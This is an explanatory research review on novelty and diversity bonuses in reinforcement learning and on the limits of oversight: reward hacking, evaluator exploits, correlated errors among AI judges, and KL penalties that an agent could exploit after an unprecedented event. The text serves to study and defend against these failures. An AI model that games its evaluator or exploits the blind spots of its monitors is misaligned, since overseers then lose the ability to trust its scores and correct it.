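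They also tested the bonus without the gate. When all answers, or only wrong ones, could earn it, accuracy on test problems fell sharply and answers became extremely long, because length was an easy way to look different. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy was still poor. This agrees with Punjwani and Goldblum's finding that a bonus for wrong answers made training unstable.

A bonus of at most 0.065 can't lift a wrong answer above a right one, so if the ungated runs used the same cap and weight, the ranking in the table can't explain the collapse. The likely cause is that GRPO takes the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If four answers to a hard problem are all wrong and earn bonuses of 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, the standard deviation is only about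 0.017, and the most unusual wrong answer gets a score of +1.73. With no bonuses, a single right answer among three wrong ones gets the same score. On problems that the model can't yet solve, a tiny bonus therefore affects training as strongly as a correct solution would.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the same amplification in training image generators, where similar images often get nearly equal rewards. Leaving out the division reduced reward hacking in the paper's experiments but didn't eliminate it.

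With a gate, a group of wrong answers earns no bonuses and has no effect on training, but bonuses still affect training when the answers are right. If the four bonuses above went to right answers, the three ordinary answers would each get −0.58, and training would make them less likely even though they are correct.

*ExTra* avoids this by adding its gated bonus after the division. When every answer in a group is right, the ordinary scores are all zero, and each answer gets only its own bonus, which is never negative. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus solved 51.1 per cent of problems in one attempt, averaged over six mathematics tests, and 70.6 per cent in at least one of 16 attempts. With plain GRPO, the figures were 47.1 and 66.4 per cent. A program checked the answers in both cases.

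Because nothing rescales the bonus afterwards, its weight matters more. The researchers varied the weight in a version of *ExTra* that also restarts failed attempts from promising halfway points:

| Bonus weight | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

At a bonus weight of 5, the model did worse than with no bonus, although the gate gave no bonus to wrong answers. Hu and colleagues found that performance fell only slightly when they raised the weight in DIVER. The division may explain the difference, since it cancels the weight completely when every answer in a group is right.

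A gate can fail in this way because it is applied to one answer at a time. Suppose a familiar method is right 90 per cent of the time and has a novelty of 0.1, while a strange method is right half the time and has a novelty of 0.9. With a weight of 1, the familiar method earns 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 on average and the strange one earns 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95. With a weight of 2, they earn 1.08 and 1.40, so training favours the method that fails half the time. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* pointed out a similar flaw in multiplying quality by diversity. Quality falls without any gaming, and the obvious remedy is a smaller weight.

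### A bonus that wrong answers can earn

Not every method needs a gate. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a bonus for answers it was unlikely to produce, including wrong ones. The bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over the answer. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, and the bonus is capped at a third of the size of that score. At full weight, a right answer scores between 1 and 1.33 in total, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.67.

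Dai and colleagues want wrong answers to receive the bonus because the most confident mistakes then get the smallest bonus and so the largest penalty. A gate would treat confident and hesitant mistakes alike. They prove that, in an idealised training step, confident mistakes lose at least as large a share of their probability as hesitant ones.

The training results depended on when the bonus stopped. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 48.2 per cent both without the bonus and with a constant bonus weight. Accuracy rose to 48.7 and 49.7 per cent with two gradual reductions in the weight, and to 50.6 per cent when the bonus started strong and ended abruptly. With a constant weight, the randomness of the model's answers kept fluctuating and training didn't settle.

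A bonus that wrong answers could earn did no damage on average in Dai and colleagues' experiment, but was disastrous in Hu and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Dai and colleagues average over tokens, so a longer answer doesn't automatically earn more. The cap may also help, but they didn't test the method without it.

Their most useful finding for overseers is that the diversity bonus kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. In ordinary training, this gap was present early on but later disappeared. With the bonus, an overseer who can check only some answers could find errors more easily by starting with the ones the model was unsure about.

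The choice of measure matters for this kind of bonus too. Before settling on surprise, Dai and colleagues tried a count bonus that sorted answers into cells by their embeddings. Most answers fell into the same few cells, so the bonus barely distinguished between lines of reasoning. *ExTra*, by contrast, solved more problems in 16 attempts with embeddings (73.2 per cent) than with surprise (67.9 per cent). A measure that fails in one method can evidently work in another, so developers have to test it with their own model and tasks.

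### When reward hacking makes outputs more alike

Reward hacking often reduces variety, because a model that has found one good exploit gains little from doing anything else. This weighs against the argument that diversity pressure leads models to exploits. He et al. saw variety fall when they trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to put requested words into pictures, with the reward set by a program that read the words. Without a KL penalty, the model rendered the words much more accurately, but its pictures became noisy and more alike, with blurred backgrounds.

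GARDO combines three remedies. The first is a KL penalty that applies only to suspicious images, the roughly 10 per cent with the highest uncertainty. An image's uncertainty is how much higher it ranks in its batch on the training reward than on the average of two other reward models. For example, if the training reward is for readable words, an image that beats 95 per cent of its batch on that reward but only 30 per cent on the other models' average has an uncertainty of 0.65. The second remedy is to update the reference policy during training, so that the penalty doesn't limit the model to its original abilities.

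GARDO's third component is the diversity term. When an image has an above-average reward, GARDO multiplies how strongly training reinforces it by its distance from the most similar image in its group. A high-reward image that nearly copies another is therefore barely reinforced. Images with below-average rewards don't receive the multiplier, so they can't benefit from being unusual.

These are the results for the word task after 600 training steps. The quality score comes from HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer:

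| Training | Word accuracy | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the diversity term. Adding it raised quality and diversity without reducing word accuracy. A second task rewarded correct numbers, colours and positions of objects. Both versions scored 0.95 on it, but the diversity term raised quality from 8.61 to 9.27 and diversity from 20.0 to 25.0. In both comparisons, the bonus seems to have reduced reward hacking.

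However, automatic models produced all the scores, so the comparison shows only that their predictions of what people would like agree. HPSv3 played no part in training, but two of the other four quality measures were the reward models used to select which images to penalize. The diversity score also uses the same image features as the diversity term. An ordinary KL penalty on every image gave higher quality than GARDO on both tasks, but a lower task score. GARDO's advantage is that it keeps most of the quality while learning the task faster.

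Li, Zhang and colleagues reward language models for an answer's quality multiplied by its diversity. They too report that their models gave better and more diverse answers than models trained for quality alone. The gain in measured quality is evidence against the idea that models always become more diverse by exploiting the evaluator, although the quality measure could share flaws with the reward.

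Developers can also keep outputs varied without rewarding variety. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators that turn random noise into an image over many steps. It updates only a few steps at first, concentrating on the early ones that most influence the finished image, and adds more later. It also drops unpromising half-finished images and branches out from promising ones. At the same level of diversity, its images scored higher than those from two earlier methods on an automatic measure of how well they matched their descriptions. As the reward rose, the earlier methods' images became cartoonish and over-saturated, while iADD's stayed photorealistic, according to the researchers. So any method that keeps training from changing too much of the model may provide some of the benefit that people credit to diversity bonuses.

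### Few exploits or many

A simple count can reconcile the seemingly conflicting results from the padded mathematics answers and the blurred images. Suppose an evaluator accepts ten honest solutions and one exploit, and scores the exploit slightly higher. A model trained on the score alone ends up using the exploit nearly every time. A strong diversity bonus that spreads the model's behaviour evenly over everything the evaluator accepts cuts the exploit's share to one in eleven, or 9 per cent.

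Now suppose there are ten honest solutions and 100 exploits. With the same even spread, exploits make up 91 per cent of the behaviour. If the exploits score no higher than honest work, training without the bonus might never have found one.

The blurred images look like the first case. They shared a recognisable style, so a term that discourages near-copies also discouraged the exploit. Irrelevant text is an extreme version of the second, because a model can add almost any text after a correct answer. On this reading, a diversity bonus is most dangerous where the evaluator ignores a large part of the behaviour and that part can vary in many ways, and most helpful where one exploit dominates. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but developers could get a first indication by checking whether known exploits resemble one another on the measure used to set the bonus.

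A model's overall variety is a poor guide to the effect of a diversity bonus. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with DIVER's bonus had a wording diversity of 0.70, against 0.81 for the same training without it. But the DIVER model was more accurate, scoring 43.1 per cent on six mathematics tests against 40.7 per cent. Wrong answers can differ from each other in more ways than right ones, so a bonus given only for right answers may lower total variety by reducing mistakes.

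Hu and colleagues also had an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rank solutions from five models for completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency. DIVER's solutions came first or tied for first in 76.4 per cent of cases, compared with 31.7 per cent for the next best model's. Irrelevant padding should lower a solution's rank on these criteria, so this is some evidence that DIVER's gate and small bonus did not produce much padding. The evidence would be stronger if people had read a sample of the solutions and counted the padded ones.

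### Runs that isolate the bonus

GARDO's comparison with and without its diversity term comes closest to the experiment needed. A fuller version would train three copies of one language model on the same tasks, with the same evaluator and number of updates. One copy would get no bonus, another an ungated bonus and the third a gated bonus. Each setup would need several training runs, because a chance discovery early on could determine whether a model learns an exploit.

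People who don't know which version produced an answer would then judge whether it completes the task, whether it contains filler and whether it exploits the evaluator. They should record these judgements separately, because in a single quality score, better writing could mask a rise in exploits. Exploits may be rare, so the samples have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 4 per cent of answers, the judges would need to read about 1,140 answers from each version, even ignoring differences between training runs.

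Tests should also cover safety, which none of the results above measures. Those results come from mathematics, general questions, writing and images, where an odd answer rarely hurts anyone. An agent that can edit files or send messages can vary its behaviour in more ways that the evaluator doesn't check. Researchers could run such an agent in a closed test environment, check whether it finishes the task, and have people review everything else it changed.

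## Whether the edge of the tested range can be detected and moved

If overseers knew as soon as the kitchen robot tried something outside its evaluator's tested range, they could withhold the novelty bonus, stop the robot or have a person judge the attempt. If they could also test the evaluator on each new behaviour before the robot moved on to the next, the tested range would grow along with the robot's abilities. Doing both requires a reliable way of recognising unfamiliar behaviour and enough people to label it.

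### Prediction error

Random network distillation can be used to detect clips outside the tested range, as well as to provide a bonus. Developers would train the predictor network on the clips they used to test the reward model, rather than on the robot's own experience. A large prediction error would then mark a clip as unlike the test clips. Nikulin and colleagues succeeded in detecting unfamiliar actions, which suggests that this could work.

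The detector can raise false alarms and can also miss changes that matter. New wallpaper may produce a large error even though it makes no difference to the plates. A knife pointing the wrong way changes only a few pixels, so the error may stay small. Developers also have to choose how large an error triggers an alarm.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a fleet of robots records 10,000 clips a day, of which 20 show behaviour outside the tested range. A detector that catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest raises about 116 alarms, and only 16 are genuine. People could check 116 clips a day, but they would not see the four that the detector missed.

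### Disagreement among evaluators

Another detector compares the scores that several reward models give the same behaviour. RUNE gives the robot a bonus where the scores differ, but overseers could treat a difference as a reason to check the behaviour.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that disagreement between reward models is informative. For each task, they trained reward models from five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed of their initial training. The reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. But when choosing the best of 16 answers on summarisation and chat tasks, two reward models from different copies picked different answers more than half the time. The reward models disagreed more as a language model was optimised against one of them. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*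 (2025) also concludes that disagreement among identically trained reward models reflects real differences in the preferences they learned.

Disagreement among reward models can't reveal a mistake they all make. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against ensembles of reward models, reward hacking decreased but did not disappear. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for quality. The reward models in each ensemble had similar flaws, so combining their scores didn't correct them.

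Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that this limit applies to any method that uses only the models' scores. Suppose three reward models give the tablecloth method 8, 8 and 9 out of 10. Its true quality may be about 8, or it may be 2 with all three models overrating it by about 6. The scores are the same either way, so only outside evidence, such as a person watching the clip, can tell the two cases apart.

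Low disagreement can even accompany high error. Suppose each of J models makes an error c that they all share plus an independent error u of its own. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

A panel of models can disagree more and still have a more accurate average score. For example, if four models each have an error variance of 1 and 0.9 of that is shared, their disagreement is 0.075 and the error variance of their average score is 0.925. If none of it is shared, their disagreement rises tenfold to 0.75, while the error variance of the average falls to 0.25.

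Real panels share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, on choosing the better of two answers. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of evidence is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives about 3.5 for this panel of ten.

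Three frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong in 8 per cent of cases and their errors have that correlation, both are wrong in about 4.8 per cent of cases, so the second is right on only about four in ten of the first one's errors. On a set of safety-related comparisons, the three models averaged 71 per cent accuracy, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, and a majority vote was right only 68 per cent of the time.

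Choosing frontier judges from different companies hardly helped, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. A different kind of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a separate type of judge from another vendor.

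Adding weaker judges helped in Hossain and colleagues' tests, because frontier and small open models shared few errors. A panel of six frontier and five open models provided about as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six frontier models alone. But weaker judges make more mistakes, which would cause more false alarms.

*RewardUQ* (2026) also compared four ways of measuring a single reward model's uncertainty, each of which gives every answer a range of plausible scores. A prediction about which of two answers is better counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. With a useful method, correct predictions are confident and wrong ones are not. No method was best throughout, and results depended heavily on the model the researchers started from. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They didn't test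 the methods during reinforcement learning, when the answers change in response to the scores.

It is also unclear whether overseers can use uncertainty to choose which behaviour to label. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this may be because the reward models in that study all started from the same language model.

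### Distance in an embedding

A third detector measures how far the embedding of a clip or answer is from the embeddings of the evaluator's data. This works only if the embedding captures the difference that matters.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how detection can fail. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its internal representations to detect pictures of dogs. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its representations of many dogs fell among those of cats.

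A reward model for clearing tables could have the same problem if it learned only to tell clear tables from cluttered ones. Its embedding might put a robot safely carrying a knife close to one pointing the knife at a child. Li and colleagues improved detection by more than ten points on average by measuring distance only along the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that worked for one kind worked less well for others. Larger models and ensembles didn't remove the problem.

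Two detectors can also give contradictory results. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three language models with different pressures to stay close to a starting model. The model under the strongest pressure gave the answers closest to the reward models' data in embedding distance, but the reward models' scores differed most on those answers. Across all three models, ranking by embedding distance gave the opposite order from ranking by the difference in scores. The evidence is weak because there were only three settings and some of the paper's measurements don't fit its explanation.

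Sometimes a detector identifies a problem too late. Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent could succeed by running right. When the coin was elsewhere, letting the agent ask a supervisor for help improved its performance. But detectors based on the agent's internal state requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

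### Why a KL penalty is an imperfect boundary

A KL penalty keeps an agent close to a reference policy without having to detect the edge of the tested range. But the reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, so an agent can stay close to it and still behave differently from people.

Suppose people never set fire to the tablecloth, but an imitator gives that action a probability of one in a million because it can't rule it out. An agent that matches the imitator, and so sets the fire once in a million dinners, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator. Its KL divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

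Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent could exploit such doubts. Their theorem assumes an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates those weights correctly as it watches trusted people act.

For any hypothesis about how people clear tables, there is a second that makes the same predictions until the kitchen lights first turn green, and then predicts whatever action earns the most reward. If the lights have never turned green, the two fit the data equally well. If the second hypothesis needs a program 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight, however many dinners the imitator has watched. Once the lights turn green, an agent can follow the reward-seeking hypothesis with a total KL divergence from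 the imitator of about 14, the natural log of a million.

For any event that has never happened, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward once the event occurs, with a bounded KL divergence from the imitator. The bound depends on the length of programs describing the event, the reward and the level of reward the policy must reach, plus a constant. It does not depend on how safe the imitated people were, or directly on how much data the imitator had. With more data, some simple events that had never happened will have happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly.

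The danger also requires a flawed reward, under which any behaviour that scores near the maximum is unacceptable, and an agent capable enough to find such behaviour. A novelty bonus is not needed, but it could make things worse by directly rewarding the agent for causing the unprecedented event. A large enough bonus for novelty relative to the reference policy can also completely cancel that policy's influence on the agent.

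No computer can run the idealised imitator, so the researchers tested a related effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher who was rewarded when a separate model rated the student's replies as positive. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from ordinary Mixtral to 10 or 20 per conversation. They had first tried a fixed penalty for divergence, but once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. A hard limit prevents this, and a novelty bonus couldn't take the agent past it.

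With the KL limit at 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start. After a few silent turns, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to further silence, so staying silent added little divergence. The share of empty turns was at least as high in longer conversations, even though the same limit had to cover more text. The average divergence per token is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent's behaviour has changed.

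The agent with a KL limit of 10 also became quieter. Under that limit, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to remarks like the student's with silence. They conclude that the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from the reference policy, which is a model of that behaviour. Silence is a mild failure, and the experiment does not test the theorem itself, but the result shows how a simple habit can fit within a modest KL limit.

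Staying close to a trusted model still helps. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it chose the one produced under the limit of 10 over the one produced under the limit of 20 in 82 per cent of cases, so the tighter limit did less damage. Cohen and colleagues also prove that limiting another common measure of distance, total variation, would be worse, because only actions that maximise the flawed reward would become more likely. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a KL penalty and better reward models complement each other.

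But even a tight limit can't guarantee that rare disasters stay rare. If the reference policy burns the tablecloth once in a million dinners, a limit of 0.1 per dinner still allows a policy that burns it about 1.2 per cent of the time.

### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

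| | By hand | Along the counter | Tablecloth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Model C | 60% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 10% | 0% | 70% |

This imitator asks for help with the remaining 30 per cent probability. If one of the models describes the person correctly, an agent that stays within a KL limit of the cautious imitator is also within that limit of the person, so it gives zero probability to any action the person would never take. But the agent may have no permitted action, and then it also has to ask for help. The exact method requires too much computation to be practical. A small ensemble of neural networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could leave out the correct model.

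An agent can treat novelty as a reason to ask for help instead of a reason for reward. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove conditions under which an agent can do this without asking forever. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, since small risks add up over many steps.

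The first result is that, without further assumptions, any agent that asks its mentor on a shrinking share of steps can face a sequence of situations in which it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. There can be too many kinds of situation for a few questions to cover.

The positive result requires the mentor to follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the answer. It also asks when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero, and so does its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

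The proof assumes that experience carries over between similar situations:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. Under this assumption, if the mentor slides plates along a dry counter, sliding them along a slightly damp one is at most slightly riskier. The assumption fails if the same action is safe in one situation and disastrous in another that looks nearly identical. Embedding distance failed to separate dogs from cats in the same way.

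The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, who has to answer whenever the agent asks. A mentor who doesn't know that a pan is hot will pass that mistake on. And the number of questions can be very large. In a space with n dimensions, it grows roughly as

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound is about 100,000 questions in a million steps for one dimension and about 720,000 for ten. The actual number may be lower, but a camera image has far more than ten dimensions.

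The original proof scores the agent only on the situations it meets, so it does not account for the agent's own actions leading it into worse ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments that the agent's actions can permanently change. The agent still comes to do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

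### Renewing the evaluator

Asking for help protects the robot during one dinner. But to extend the tested range, developers have to collect examples of the new behaviour, label them, retrain the evaluator on some and test it on the rest. Then they can let the agent explore further and repeat the process.

Meta used such a cycle in 2023 for the chat version of its language model Llama 2. It collected human comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from its latest models, so that the reward model's data kept up with the answers it had to score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining under controlled conditions and found that over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds, though each round helped less than the last. Restarting the language model from its original version every round was reliable but limited how far it could improve.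 Other ways of starting a round often failed to undo damage from early over-optimisation, so an agent can keep the faults it learned from an evaluator even after the evaluator is repaired.

Whether renewal keeps up is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a novelty bonus leads the kitchen robot to 40 new kinds of behaviour per round and each needs 50 human labels. That takes 2,000 labels. A budget of 1,000 covers 20 kinds and leaves the other 20 unchecked, and the backlog grows every round:

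| | Labels needed per round | Unchecked after one round | Unchecked after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 new kinds | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Bonus reduced, 30 new kinds | 1,500 | 10 | 50 |
| Bonus reduced, 20 new kinds | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 new kinds in 20 groups | 1,000 | 0 | 0, if the groups are sound |

Halving the bonus weight won't necessarily halve the number of new kinds of behaviour, so developers would have to count them and adjust the weight. They could also switch the bonus off every other round and use that round to catch up on testing the evaluators.

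Grouping reduces the number of labels needed without slowing exploration, but it relies on the evaluator being about equally accurate on everything in a group. If one dangerous variant makes up 2 per cent of a group, there is a 36 per cent chance that 50 randomly chosen clips will not include it. Developers would probably form the groups using embeddings, which may put the dangerous variant with harmless ones.

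Fifty labels per kind may also be too few. Even if people agree with the evaluator on all 50, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6 per cent, which might be acceptable for stacking plates but not for carrying knives. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, developers need about 300 labels per kind, all agreeing with the evaluator, so a budget of 1,000 covers only three kinds of behaviour. Labels they use for retraining can't count towards this test.

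AI judges could supply labels cheaply, but retraining on those labels won't correct an error the judges share with the reward model. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find these shared errors. It also makes sense to use some of the human labels on randomly chosen clips, because a detector will never send people the unfamiliar behaviour it misses. With 100 random clips, people have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that makes up 2 per cent of what the robot does.

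When the labels run out, developers can withhold the novelty bonus for the 20 kinds of behaviour they know are unchecked and have the robot ask before using them. Or they can restrict the robot to methods they have already checked until the next batch of labels arrives. The robot then explores only as fast as people can label what it finds.
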